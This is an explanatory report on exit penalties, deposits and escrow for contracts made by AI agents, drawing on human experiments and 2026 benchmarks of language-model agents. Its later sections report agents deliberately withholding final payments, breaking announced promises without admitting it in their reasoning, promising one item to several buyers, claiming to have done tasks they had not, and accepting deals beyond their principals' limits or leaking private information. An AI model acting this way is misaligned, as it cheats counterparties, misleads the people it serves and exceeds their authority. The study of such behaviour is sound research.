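Even the agents that planned better in these simulations followed fixed rules. The researchers wrote the formulas the agents used to estimate future prices, and programmed them to assume that when both sides might leave, each was equally likely to go first. Such simulations are good for comparing penalty rules while the agents' strategies stay the same, and they can reveal unplanned side effects, such as the endless loops. They can't show what an agent would do if it were free to look for weaknesses in the rules, because the programmed agents couldn't invent new strategies. The limit on speculators' profits is stronger evidence on this point because it holds for any set of bids, including ones nobody has thought of yet, as long as the seller follows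 the rules and everyone pays what they owe.

The difference matters for the finding that modest penalties work well, because every agent in An and Lesser's markets could hold only one contract at a time. No agent could reserve nine partners and drop eight, so An and Lesser did not test whether a penalty of 10 would deter this.

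## How people respond to exit fees: experiments and field data

The programmed agents in these simulations left a deal whenever their formulas favoured leaving. People may behave differently, which matters because they instruct the AI agents and are the other party to many of the agents' deals. If a customer feels bound by her word, she has a reason to stay in the contract besides an $80 penalty. But if a stated fee makes her feel free to leave, it may cause some of the cancellations it was meant to prevent.

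### Fines for late parents

The best-known evidence comes from ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, in 1998. The centres closed at four o'clock, and a teacher had to stay with any child whose parents were late. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, counted late collections for four weeks. Six centres, chosen at random, then announced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for a delay of 10 minutes or more, on top of a monthly fee of about $380. The other four changed nothing. After 12 weeks the six centres dropped the fine, and the counting continued for four more. The averages below come from the paper's figures for each centre.

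| Late collections per centre per week | Before the fine | During the fine | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness rose in all six centres and stayed high after the fine ended. Late collections averaged 6.5 per centre in the first week of the fine, slightly fewer than the week before, but had reached 17.2 by the fourth week.

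The famous explanation in "A Fine Is a Price" is that late parents had been relying on a teacher's kindness and tried not to do so too often. The fine put a price on the extra time, and many parents were happy to pay it. The fine was about what a babysitter would have charged, since babysitters earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour and parents rarely came after half past four. But the extra time had previously been free, so a low price alone can't explain why parents took more of it.

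Gneezy and Rustichini also give an explanation in which nobody's feelings change. The parents' contract did not mention lateness, so a parent might have feared that too many delays would get the child expelled. A manager who responds with a small fine shows that she probably won't do anything worse. Parents test this over a few weeks, and removing the fine gives them no reason to start worrying again. This fits the slow rise in lateness and the lack of any fall after the fine was removed. To account for the last four weeks, the price explanation must also assume that people keep treating something as a commodity once it has been for sale.

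Gneezy and Rustichini concluded that their data could not rule out either explanation. They found some support for the first in a separate experiment, in which people promised a tenth of a shekel for each correct answer in an IQ test did worse than people promised nothing. Later writers have generally preferred the price explanation. Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues (2019), for example, summarise the study as showing that the fine crowded out parents' own motivation to be on time.

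Ten centres in one part of one city are also a narrow basis for a general rule about fees. Gneezy and Rustichini expected a large enough fine to reduce lateness. They mention American centres that announce large fees at the start of the year and charge more for longer delays. These centres seem to have few late parents, though Gneezy and Rustichini did not measure this. A French city that later fined parents at its municipal centres did not see lateness rise as it had in Haifa. The city had consulted parents, explained the burden on staff, and based the fine on the length of the delay and the family's income.

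The two explanations lead to different advice for someone setting a decommitment penalty. If a small fine reassures people that nothing worse will happen, a removal firm should also say what it does about customers who cancel repeatedly. If a fine works as a price, the firm should set it high enough to cover its loss, because guilt will no longer discourage customers from cancelling. In Haifa, the owner kept the fine, and the teacher who stayed late got nothing extra.

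### What it takes to break a promise

Wilkinson-Ryan (2012) argues in *Legal Promise and Psychological Contract* that most people think of a contract as a promise to do what was agreed, and do not accept that paying damages is just as good. She describes an experiment by Christoph Vanberg in which pairs of players exchanged promises to share money before they knew which of them would control it. The player in control could keep 14 euros and give nothing, or keep 10 and give the partner a five-in-six chance of 12. Vanberg then gave half the players new partners. Players were less likely to share with a new partner, even when they knew someone else had promised that partner a share. They seem to have felt more bound by their own promises than by their partners' expectations.

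This may matter when software makes the promise. Wilkinson-Ryan also cites findings that people are less likely to perform a contract once it has been transferred to someone new, and more likely to comply with terms they negotiated than with terms they had to take or leave. The woman whose agent booked the van neither gave the firm her word nor negotiated with it, so she may feel less bound than if she had booked by phone herself. However, none of these experiments involved an AI agent.

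In *Demand for Breach*, Wilkinson-Ryan (2014) measured how much money it takes to overcome the feeling of obligation. She ran a game with 90 people, mostly students, in 45 pairs. The sender in each pair had $6 and could pass $4 of it to the receiver, who would get triple that amount, $12. First, 44 of the 45 receivers said they would hand back $6. Then 43 of the senders passed the money. The receivers learned only afterward about a second task, which cost $10 to enter and paid between $11 and $30. Anyone who took it could return only $2 to the sender.

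If the receiver took the task, the sender lost $4 and got no compensation. The middle column subtracts this loss from the receiver's extra profit and is positive every time, so the pair still gained in total.

| Receiver's extra profit from breaking the deal | Joint gain | Receivers willing to break it |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | $1 | 19% |
| $7 | $3 | 30% |
| $10 | $6 | 42% |
| $12 | $8 | 51% |
| $18 | $14 | 65% |
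| $24 | $20 | 72% |

The typical receiver wanted about $12 extra to break the deal, twice what keeping the promise paid, and 28 per cent refused even $24. A receiver who cared only about money would have broken it at every level. When asked why taking the task might be wrong, more receivers strongly agreed that it meant going back on their word than that it disappointed the sender or repaid generosity badly. The stakes were small, and receivers might have been more willing to break the deal if they could have compensated the sender. Those who would break it for $5 said afterwards that they had never intended to keep the promise, so roughly one deal in five was insincere from the start.

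People can feel the same reluctance about much larger sums. Seiler (2016), in *Do Liquidated Damages Clauses Affect Strategic Mortgage Default Morality?*, cites surveys in which 80 to 90 per cent of the public thought it immoral to stop paying a mortgage one can afford. *Demand for Breach* describes a questionnaire in which some people said they would walk away from their mortgage as soon as the home was worth less than the loan, but most would wait until the home had lost about half its value.

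### Permission to leave

People feel less obliged to keep a contract when it states what leaving costs. Wilkinson-Ryan (2010), in *Do Liquidated Damages Encourage Breach?*, used online questionnaires to ask people for the smallest gain that would persuade them to breach an imaginary contract. Some read that the contract fixed the damages, while others read the same story except that "the law of contracts" would determine them. People were more willing to breach when the contract fixed the sum. She argues that a stated sum makes clear what each side expects, so someone who pays it has not gone back on the deal.

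A decommitment penalty is designed to have this effect, so it should bring people closer to the models, in which they leave whenever the saving exceeds the fee. That does harm if the firm set a low fee because it was counting on its customers' sense of duty. In *The Moral-Hazard Effect of Liquidated Damages*, Depoorter, Freund and Hoeppner (2017) warn of another problem, moral hazard, which is the tendency to take less care when someone else bears part of the consequences.

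A second study in *Demand for Breach* compared a fee with free cancellation. In an online survey, 200 people imagined they had signed a contract to buy a used car for $10,000 and then saw an almost identical one for less. Some were told that state law gave them 24 hours to cancel for free, and the others that leaving was a breach that would cost them $500. The savings below are what the buyer would keep after any fee.

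| Saving after any fee | Would leave, free cancellation | Would leave, $500 fee |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 29% | 25% |
| $300 | 47% | 34% |
| $500 | 65% | 56% |
| $1,000 | 80% | 67% |
| $2,000 | 82% | 76% |

Since the fee has already been deducted, a buyer who thought only about money would answer the same way in both columns. The survey's buyers seemed somewhat less willing to leave when leaving counted as a breach, but the difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance and may partly reflect the extra arithmetic that the fee required. People who imagined selling a car showed no clear difference. In the first column, 18 per cent of buyers would not cancel to save $2,000, even though they had a legal right to cancel for free. The cars were imaginary, and Wilkinson-Ryan notes that some people in such surveys demand absurd sums before they will breach, writing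 one digit and filling the rest of the line with zeros.

People also tend to think that whatever they signed is binding. *Legal Promise and Psychological Contract* reports that people who read a contract with a clause excluding liability were less inclined to sue, although a court would almost certainly have ignored the clause. A penalty too high to enforce may therefore still keep a customer in a contract, though an AI agent that knows the law might refuse to pay it.

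Wilkinson-Ryan and Hoffman report in *Breach Is For Suckers* that people judge a breach to make a profit more harshly than a breach to avoid a loss. The removal firm would probably forgive a customer whose flat sale fell through sooner than one whose agent had found a cheaper van, even though both pay the same $80. *Retaliation, Remedies, and Contracts* (2019) found that people retaliate less when expectation damages cover their loss.

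### Damage rules in a laboratory

Unlike these studies, which all centre on a promise, *Breach remedies, reliance and renegotiation* (Sloof, Oosterbeek and colleagues, 2001) left the promise out and tested the economic theory of damages directly. In this Amsterdam experiment, 200 students played for money in pairs, each with a buyer and a seller who could trade at a price of 600 points. The buyer first chose how much to invest. An investment of I cost I² points and made the trade worth 1,000 + 100·I. The seller then learned whether an outsider would pay 7,000 or nothing, and could leave by paying damages. Finally, the two could renegotiate by taking turns to make offers.

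An investment is wasted if the seller trades with the outsider. The best investment is therefore 40 if the outsider pays 7,000 one time in five, and 20 if the outsider does so three times in five. Each group of 40 students played under one of five rules.

| Rule | Average investment, rare outside offers (best is 40) | Average investment, frequent outside offers (best is 20) | Share of possible joint gain, rare offers | Share of possible joint gain, frequent offers |
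|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | 28.8 | 21.9 | 68% | 83% |
| Seller can't leave without consent | 49.9 | 46.6 | 94% | 78% |
| Fixed sum of 3,400 | 46.7 | 32.2 | 73% | 81% |
| Expectation damages | 52.5 | 49.3 | 87% | 76% |
| Reliance damages | 58.1 | 68.9 | 72% | 51% |

The theory predicted investment well. Buyers with a right to full compensation invested about 50 however likely a good outside offer was, and under reliance damages they invested even more when such offers were frequent. They invested less under the fixed sum, which works like a decommitment penalty. When good outside offers were frequent, average investment under the fixed sum fell to 25.8 by the buyers' last decision.

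In theory, the fixed sum should also have produced the whole possible gain, but it fell well short. When outside offers were rare, failed or prolonged bargaining destroyed 19 per cent of the possible gain, about three times as much as poor investment did. Under the three rules with damages, sellers' choices to stay or leave matched the theory in 78 to 92 per cent of cases, but sellers wrongly left far more often than they wrongly stayed. After a seller wrongly left, the pair had to bargain again in order to trade, and each round of disagreement used up a quarter of what there was to share.

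*An Experimental Comparison of Reliance Levels under Alternative Breach Remedies* (Sloof, Leuven and colleagues, 2003) reports an earlier version of the experiment, in which students could not renegotiate. It found no overinvestment when damages were a fixed sum, and joint gains under all three damage rules were higher than in the version with renegotiation. This result runs against economists' usual expectation that bargaining will repair a badly chosen penalty.

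The first four rules produced statistically indistinguishable results when outside offers were frequent. When outside offers were rare, a contract that the seller could not leave unilaterally did about as well as expectation damages and better than the fixed sum. In the published version of the study, Riedl, Sloof and colleagues (2006) concluded that sophisticated damages are less necessary than the theory suggests.

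The Amsterdam sellers were quick to leave, while many of the American receivers refused to, even for four times their original profit. One likely reason is the wording. In Amsterdam the computer supplied the contract, nobody promised anything, and the seller chose between options marked X and Y. This is only a guess, because the two games differ in many other ways, but it fits Vanberg's finding that people feel bound by promises they have made themselves.

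### A fee set for people and paid by agents

An AI agent may not treat leaving a contract as breaking a promise. Suppose leaving costs the other side L, the fee is F, and a person needs to gain an extra m before she will break her word. She leaves when her saving exceeds F + m. If only money counts, she should leave when her saving exceeds L, so the right fee for her is L − m. For an agent told only to save money, m is zero and the right fee is L.

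In the house move, suppose the firm can't refill the Saturday and would lose $200, and the woman would feel too bad to cancel for a gain of less than $50. With a fee of $150, she cancels only if moving her booking saves her at least $200, enough to cover the firm's loss. Her agent would cancel for a saving of $160, which leaves the two sides $40 worse off in total. No single fee is right for everyone, because m is close to zero for some people and very large for others. A firm that has adjusted its fee in response to the cancellations it sees has allowed for this mixture without knowing it.

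The used-car survey gives a rough idea of the size of the problem. With a $500 fee and a net saving of $100, a quarter of the buyers would leave. Suppose each departure costs the dealer $800 before the fee. With 100 such buyers, the dealer would lose $7,500 after collecting fees from the 25 who left. If all 100 used agents that considered only the price, all would leave and the dealer would lose $30,000. But if each departure cost the dealer only $300 before the fee, the same agents would be an improvement, because people's scruples would otherwise prevent exits that benefit the two sides together.

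A cancellation fee that already covers the seller's whole loss doesn't need to change when customers start using agents. Agents pose the most risk to sellers who offer free or very cheap cancellation and rely on customers not to abuse it. A customer can give her agent some of her own restraint, for instance by telling it not to cancel a booking to save less than $50. But the seller can't see that instruction, and the customer has a reason to leave it out.

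## How language model agents keep and break agreements: experiments

How well an exit fee works on AI agents depends on whether they share people's reluctance to break a deal. Several experiments from 2026 measure how agents built on language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, treat their agreements.

### A catering contract in plain language

The fullest test is ContractSim, which Sajja and Zimmermann (2026) built with Max Kleiman-Weiner and Tan Zhi-Xuan and describe in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*. One agent plays a customer who wants regular deliveries of pizza, pasta and soup, and another plays a caterer who makes them from mozzarella, basil and tomatoes. They negotiate prices, quantities and payment dates in ordinary English for up to 50 rounds, then carry out the contract over 11 weeks. The customer pays in the six odd-numbered weeks, and the caterer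 buys ingredients and delivers in the five even-numbered weeks.

In the hardest versions, mozzarella costs either $1 or $3 a unit, an order for six units may bring only three, and leftover stock spoils. Only the caterer sees the prices and the stock. After signing, the two sides can't talk, renegotiate or get a refund.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol negotiated with one another and with copies of themselves, and reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations. When nothing was random, their contracts were close to the best possible. In the harshest environment, only 3 of the 9 pairings produced contracts that benefited both sides on average. A simple program that started with high demands and gradually conceded did better there than the models.

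The models also left out contingency clauses, such as a rule for what happens when ingredients run short, unless the researchers suggested them. Even then, the clauses did little to make the contracts easier to fulfil. Sandholm and Lesser objected to contingency contracts partly because programmers would find them laborious to write. Language models can write such clauses in seconds, but these results suggest that writing useful ones is still hard. The models did not have the option of using an exit price instead.

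To study how agents carry out a contract, the researchers wrote 180 contracts of varying difficulty and gave each one to a fresh agent. The other side was always a program with a fixed strategy:

- The complier keeps to the contract whatever the other side does, and earns as much as it can within the terms.
- The exploiter does what pays best against a complier, which in this game means paying nothing or delivering nothing from the start.
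- The conditional complier keeps to the contract until it sees the other side break it, and then stops dealing.

Language models played in 3,240 of the 4,860 games, and the fixed programs played one another in the rest. The table shows how often each agent broke the contract first when it faced a conditional complier, a partner that would have cooperated to the end. The customer's payoff includes the $200 it starts with.

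| Agent | Broke the contract as customer | Payoff as customer | Broke the contract as supplier | Profit as supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 27% | $347 | 42% | $54 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 44% | $356 | 16% | $41 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 90% | $366 | 29% | $55 |
| Conditional complier | 0% | $344 | 3% | $49 |

GPT-5.6-Sol typically withheld the last payment, which falls due in week 11. The final delivery is in week 10, so the caterer can no longer respond. By breaking contracts, GPT-5.6-Sol gained $166 on top of the customer's starting $200, compared with a gain of $144 for the program that always paid a cooperative partner.

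A customer that cared only about its payoff would have withheld the last payment whenever one was due. Yet Claude Opus 5 kept the contract in nearly three quarters of its games as a customer, and Gemini 3.6 Flash in more than half. Either these agents were somewhat reluctant to break a contract or they overlooked an easy gain. Either way, it is too simple to assume that an AI agent breaks a contract whenever it would gain by doing so, and a fee that suits one model may not suit another.

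### Deliberate breaches and accidental ones

Sajja and Zimmermann had a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, read the agents' written reasoning and classify the breaches. It judged 93.6% of the customers' breaches deliberate, averaged across the three models. This excludes 63 of GPT-5.6-Sol's 162 breaches as a customer, which had no usable reasoning. Among suppliers, the average was 55.6%. Claude Opus 5 breached deliberately in 89% of its classified cases and Gemini 3.6 Flash in only 28%. Gemini mostly breached because it ran out of ingredients or cash, and it earned less than the program that tried to comply.

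A penalty can make a deliberate breach unprofitable, but an agent that runs out of tomatoes by mistake pays it without having chosen to breach. In that case, the penalty helps only if it leads the agent or its developers to plan better.

One Claude Opus 5 supplier delivered as promised until the remaining payments no longer covered the cost of its ingredients. It then stopped, reasoning that losing those payments would cost it less than continuing to deliver. The remaining payments were in effect an exit price, although nobody had set one, and their size depended on the payment schedule rather than the customer's loss. In the harshest environment, a pizza is worth $12 to the customer and its ingredients cost between $4 and $8, before any losses in delivery. A supplier that stops when it is owed only $3 for a pizza therefore saves money but can leave the two sides worse off in total.

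The models broke easy contracts about as often as hard ones when the researchers varied the chance that a careful supplier could fulfil the contract from 55% to 95%, so difficulty doesn't explain the breaches. Adding clauses that excused or repaired a shortfall didn't reduce breaches either. The researchers found the same pattern when they changed the setting from catering to hotel cleaning or computer hosting.

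The researchers told some agents to avoid breaking the contract unilaterally, and told others that a breach might cost them future contracts with the same partner. Breach rates fell sharply, to between 2.8% and 13.1%. With both instructions, customers' payoffs dropped towards those of the complying program. Suppliers' profits dropped well below the program's, probably because suppliers bought too many ingredients to avoid falling short. The game didn't repeat, so the warning about future contracts worked only through the prompt.

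The models rarely let a dishonest partner exploit them for long. As customers, they stopped paying in at least 89.5% of the games in which an exploiting supplier broke the contract first. As a supplier, Claude Opus 5 was the slowest to react and lost almost $20 on average to customers who never paid. GPT-5.6-Sol lost nothing because it waited for some payment before delivering.

ContractSim measured breach in contracts that stated no exit penalty, and its standard prompt told each agent to maximise its own payoff. A penalty clause would not have changed the result unless someone could collect the penalty, because a customer who can safely withhold $20 can also withhold the penalty for doing so.

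### Agreements that a program enforces

One way to guarantee payment is to have software carry out the agreement. Researchers tried this with simpler learning agents before they tried it with language models. In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) used reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The agents could agree in advance to transfer reward to one another depending on what each of them did.

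In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, for example, two cooperators get 3 each, while a lone defector gets 5 and its partner gets nothing. Suppose the players sign a contract under which a lone defector gives its partner 3. The defector then ends up with 2 and the partner with 3, so each player does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. Any transfer above 2 has this effect.

Christoffersen and colleagues proved a much more general result for games with many steps in which every agent can see the whole situation. If the agents can choose from a rich enough set of contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium produces the highest possible total reward. In such an equilibrium, each agent does the best it can for itself at every point in the game. The researchers also ran experiments with agents based on neural networks and developed a training method that reached high total rewards. The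 proof assumes the transfers happen automatically, so it does not cover the choice GPT-5.6-Sol faced in week 11 of whether to withhold payment.

Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, compared enforced and unenforced agreements between language models. Their test, CT-Bench, is a board game on a four-by-four grid of mostly red and blue squares. Stepping on a square uses up a chip of the same colour. One player's starting chips are almost all red and the other's are almost all blue. A player that reaches the far corner scores 20 points plus 5 for each chip it has left. Otherwise it scores nothing. The two often need each other's chips, so they promise to supply chips for some of each other's moves. A player can later refuse to supply a chip, or may have run out.

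Without a contract, the players failed to make 32% of promised payments on average. The rate ranged from 1% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B, a small model from Alibaba. The researchers then let the players sign a contract listing the squares each would pay for. A program made those payments automatically, and a player that lacked the chips had its score set to zero immediately.

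With this contract, the players' combined score rose from 77% to 89% of the maximum, and they made 38% fewer unenforced promises. On boards where only one player needed help, the weaker player's score rose by 68% and the stronger player's didn't change significantly.

The zero score is a very heavy penalty, since a player that takes the shortest route and gives nothing away finishes with 70 points, and a chip is worth 5. But it applies only to players that cannot hand over what they owe, because the program makes the transfer automatically and doesn't let them refuse. The signed terms are therefore close to a full commitment contract. The improvement comes from the automatic transfer and the threat of a zero together, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

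The wording of the contract also mattered. In another version, the players kept their agreement in ordinary language, and a separate AI model read the negotiation at each turn to decide whether the agreement covered the move. On boards where each player needed the other, both reached the corner in 46% of games, compared with 61% with no contract and 79% with the coded one. The agents' reasoning suggests this was because they often turned down further trades on the grounds that they already had a contract, even though it covered too few squares for them to reach the corner.

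These models were older than those in ContractSim, and each played against a copy of itself. Two copies of an honest model may keep their promises for reasons that don't apply when one of them plays against a different model.

### A price that the buyer can drop for free

Contracts can also fail without anyone breaking them, if one side can leave without penalty. *Does a Renegotiable Option Protect Investment Between LLM Agents?* (Yao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tests this with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol in a game that is a form of the hold-up problem. A seller can spend $8,000 adapting a product for one buyer, which raises its value to that buyer from $10,000 to $22,000. Nobody else has any use for it. Once the seller has spent the money, a buyer free to name its own price can offer almost nothing.

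The researchers repeated a laboratory experiment that Eva Hoppe and Patrick Schmitz had run with people. The table shows how often both sides took part and the seller made the investment.

| Contract | People | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| None, so the buyer names a price | 41.5% | 0% |
| The buyer may buy at $15,000 or not at all | 90.9% | 100% |
| The buyer may buy at $15,000, or drop that price and name another | 67.2% | 0% |
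| The sale happens automatically at $15,000 | 23.4% | 0% |

People and AI agents differed most under the third contract. In theory it is worthless, because the buyer can ignore the agreed price without penalty. Many people invested anyway, and Hoppe and Schmitz suggest that the contract gave both sides a sense of what each was entitled to. The AI sellers expected the buyer to ignore the agreed price, and in the games every buyer offered almost nothing. Under the last contract, the AI buyers refused to sign because they foresaw that a seller with a guaranteed price would not invest.

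These agents also had instructions to maximise profit, but removing the instruction hardly changed how often they invested with no contract or with either version of the option. The wording of the prompt alone is therefore less likely to explain the breaches in ContractSim. However, declining to invest differs from refusing to pay a debt, and an agent might be willing to do one and not the other.

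With the game's payoffs, a flat exit fee would not fix the third contract. Suppose the buyer must pay the seller a fee to drop the $15,000 price, and can then get the product for almost nothing, as in the experiment. The buyer will pay $15,000 or the fee, whichever is lower, whether or not the seller has adapted the product, so the seller still saves $8,000 by not adapting it. The large penalty in the Boeing example worked because Boeing's investment lowered its own costs. Here the investment benefits only the buyer, and a fee that doesn't depend on it gives the seller no reason to invest.

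### Promises with no contract behind them

Agents also make looser commitments, such as announcing what they are about to do. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine models in six games for groups of three to five players. In one game, each player decides how many fish to take from a lake whose stock collapses if the group takes too many. Each agent publicly announced an action, saw everyone's announcements, and then privately chose what to do.

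The agents departed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios on average. In games with only two possible actions, they took more than 70% of the opportunities to profit by doing so. Some departures left the group no worse off or even helped it, so the rate of departure overstates the harm. The researchers also wrote the announcements, so the agents had not chosen to make the promises they broke, and they faced no consequences for breaking them.

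Agents that write their own promises may keep more of them. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) describes groups of agents that decide how many tokens to contribute to a common pot. One of Alibaba's Qwen models broke 13.3% of its 143 explicit promises, about ten times the rate of any other model but still far below 56.6%. The lower rate doesn't show that making a promise oneself creates a sense of obligation in a model, as it seems to in people, because an agent that chooses its own words can avoid promising what it doesn't mean to do.

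When most of the models that Shi and colleagues tested broke a promise, their reasoning usually didn't acknowledge it. A company that searches its agents' reasoning for admissions of breach could therefore miss many cases. The agents in ContractSim did breach deliberately. The results may differ because those agents had a full contract in front of them, with amounts due each week, and because the model that classified their breaches also used their orders and payments.

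Insincere commitment is harder to observe because it depends on what the agent expects when it makes the deal. Promising the same thing to several people is a visible sign of it. *BazaarBench* (2026) simulates a marketplace where AI agents trade for private individuals. No prompt asked the agents to break the rules, but when the researchers added sales targets and deadlines to the prompts, attempts to promise one item to several buyers rose from 71 to 107, with increases for all five models tested.

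The targets also led the agents to commit to more deals, 1,921 instead of 1,457, so the number of double promises per 100 deals rose only from 4.9 to 5.6. Most of the increase in total double promises came from the additional deals, and a smaller part from more reckless promising. Buyers still fared worse, as the share of completed purchases linked to one of three kinds of seller failure rose from 14% to 19%. Under deadline pressure, nearly all of these purchases involved an item that the seller had also promised to someone else.

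### Deals the agent cannot keep or should not have made

An agent can also let people down without seeking any gain, by promising something it can't do. For example, an assistant that runs only when the user writes to it may reply "I'll remind you tomorrow." In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave several models 293 requests that could prompt such promises. Without tools or information about their own limits, four small models that anyone can download gave faulty replies 45.9% of the time. They promised something impossible in 37.2% of replies and claimed to have already done it in 8.7%. GPT-6.1 Sol gave faulty replies only 4.4% of the time, mostly because it told users what it couldn't do.

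GPT-6.1 Sol also graded all the replies, including its own. A comparison with human graders showed that it flagged too many replies, but the small models' rate was still at least 31.5% after the researchers allowed for every such error.

Tang and colleagues tried three ways to reduce faulty replies. When the small models had no tools, telling them plainly what they could and couldn't do reduced faulty replies to 25.0%. When they had a scheduling tool, the same information made no difference, because some still promised reminders without setting them. Strict instructions to use the tool or refuse worked better, but the models then refused some reminders they could have set. Checking each reply and having the model rewrite the faulty ones removed more failures and led to fewer needless refusals.

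Suppose the removal firm asks the woman's agent to confirm the van by Thursday, and treats silence as a cancellation. The agent promises to confirm but never runs again, so she owes $80. A higher penalty would have increased her bill without changing what the agent did, because the agent never weighed the cost of breaking its promise.

A person may also want to leave a deal because her agent should never have made it. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) introduces SovereignNegotiation-Bench, in which an agent bargains for a simulated person over things such as refunds, medical bills and rental deposits. The other side follows a script. The simulated person limits what the agent may accept, and in 30% of the situations she tightens those limits partway through.

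Across 17 downloadable models, 13% of the agreements reached after such a change met only the old limit. In 48% of all agreements, the model breached at least one of three duties that a human agent would owe: to respect the principal's limit, to ask for approval when required, and to keep private information private. Models often revealed the principal's limit to the scripted opponent, which then offered exactly that amount. The best model represented its principal faithfully in 75% of cases, while a simple program written with knowledge of the test did so in 92%. Liu did not test the leading commercial models, which might do better.

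A deal that an agent makes by mistake generally binds the principal, so an exit penalty sets the cost of undoing it. If 13 out of 100 bookings ignored a customer's latest instructions and she cancelled each for $80, the mistakes would add $10.40 to the average booking. Under a full commitment contract, she couldn't cancel any of them. If the fee is lower than the firm's loss, however, the firm pays for part of her agent's carelessness. A software check can avoid some of these costs. Liu added one to a small Qwen model, and it blocked nearly all commitments that the principal hadn't authorised, but it did nothing to stop the agent from giving away private information.

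### How breach changes with the size of the penalty

No published experiment appears to have tested how the size of a stated exit penalty affects how often language model agents leave an agreement. In one similar experiment, reported in *From Apology to Action* (2026), an agent that apologises for a betrayal can offer its partner compensation, but it chooses the amount after the betrayal. Wyse and colleagues list penalties for defection among the things they want to test next.

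*M3-BENCH* (2026) includes the closest design. Two agents each put down a deposit of 2 and then choose whether to cooperate or breach, with the same payoffs as in the prisoner's dilemma above. An agent that breaches alone loses its deposit to the other, so it gets 3 instead of 5, the same as if it had cooperated. A lone breach would be more profitable than cooperating if the deposit were 1, and less profitable if it were 3. The benchmark compares a deposit of 2 with no deposit, so it tests only one deposit size, at which a purely self-interested agent with a cooperative partner would be indifferent between cooperating and breaching.

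A modified ContractSim could provide a fuller test. Suppose the customer's last payment is $20 and the organisers deduct a penalty from any customer that withholds it. Across many games, they could set the penalty at $0, $10, $20, $30 and $40. A customer that only maximised its money would withhold the payment when the penalty was below $20 and pay when it was above. If a model paid when the penalty was $10, it would be giving up a $10 gain to keep the contract, so its reluctance to break the contract would be equivalent to at least $10.

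Such a test would also show whether a small penalty can backfire. As a customer, Claude Opus 5 kept most of its contracts when breach carried no penalty. With a stated fee of $5, it might treat withholding the payment as a permitted choice, as people seem to do when damages are fixed, and breach more often.

The agents would also need good reasons to leave a contract. In ContractSim, no cheaper caterer appears after signing, so withholding the last payment only moves money from one side to the other. An agent that never broke a contract would get a perfect score for cooperation, but in the house move it would also turn down a $150 saving that cost the firm only $40. To find the right penalty, researchers would have to count both the useful and the harmful exits it prevents.

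## Deposits and escrow: models and systems in use

A penalty deters breach only if someone can collect it. Suppose an agent's contract sets a penalty of 50 for leaving, which equals the other side's loss, but the agent's principal has only 10 that anyone could seize. A new offer would save the principal 30. That is less than the penalty but more than the 10 the principal would actually lose, so the agent leaves. The principal gains 20, and the other side ends up 40 worse off. A penalty of 500 would have the same effect, because the other side could still collect only 10.

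Lawyers call such a party judgment-proof. Shavell (1986) analysed this for accidents in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. Someone with assets of $30,000 treats liability of $100,000 the same as liability of $30,000, and so takes too many risks and too little care. Limited assets likewise make a party leave a contract too readily. The table extends the example to savings equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Its figures are averages over all cases, including those in which the agent stays.

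| Most the agent's side can lose | Chance that it leaves | Its gain | Other side's loss | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 or more | 50% | 12.5 | 0 | 12.5 |
| 30 | 70% | 24.5 | 14 | 10.5 |
| 10 | 90% | 40.5 | 36 | 4.5 |
| 0 | 100% | 50 | 50 | 0 |

The principal normally owes the penalty, but may be a company with no money, an anonymous account holder, or someone not worth suing over $80. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan distinguish wrongdoers who can't pay from those who escape detection, two groups that earlier writers had treated as one. A deposit solves the first problem because the money is already set aside, but not the second, because someone still has to show that a breach took place.

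### The least deposit that prevents breach

Let G be the most a party could gain by breaking the deal, and q the chance that the other side detects the breach and proves it. The party puts down a deposit D, loses it if the other side proves a breach, and otherwise gets it back. Breaking the deal then brings at most G − qD on average, so a party that cares only about money never gains from it if

D ≥ G/q

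If the possible gain is 40, the deposit must be at least 50 when the chance of proof is 80 per cent, and at least 100 when the chance is 40 per cent.

A deposit this large also stops efficient breaches. To allow only those breaches, the deposit should be L/q, so that the expected payment equals the other side's loss, L. In the house move, a customer who cancels does so openly, so q is 1 and an $80 deposit has the same effect as the $80 penalty. A firm that sends one mover instead of two is harder to catch. If customers can prove this only half the time, q is 0.5 and the firm's deposit has to be twice their loss.

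The deposit must be larger still if honest parties sometimes lose theirs. Suppose a party that keeps its promise loses the deposit with probability w, because the holder misjudges the evidence or simply keeps the money. Performing now costs wD on average, and the condition becomes

D ≥ G/(q − w)

With G at 40, q at 0.8 and w at 0.1, the minimum deposit rises from 50 to about 57, and an honest party expects to lose about 6 of it. If w is 0.6, the minimum is 200 and an honest party expects to lose 120, so it would sign only for a much better price. If honest parties are as likely as cheats to lose their deposits, no deposit can deter cheating. This makes the other party to the contract a poor choice to hold the deposit, since it profits from finding fault. Escrow avoids this problem by giving the money to a third party or a program, which both sides then have to trust.

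### What deposits cost

A deposit also ties up money. At an interest rate of 10 per cent a year, locking up $500 for 60 days costs about $8. That is a small amount for one booking, but a firm with 1,000 open bookings would need $500,000 for deposits. Tying up money also helps discourage an agent from reserving nine sellers and dropping eight, because it must fund nine deposits at once.

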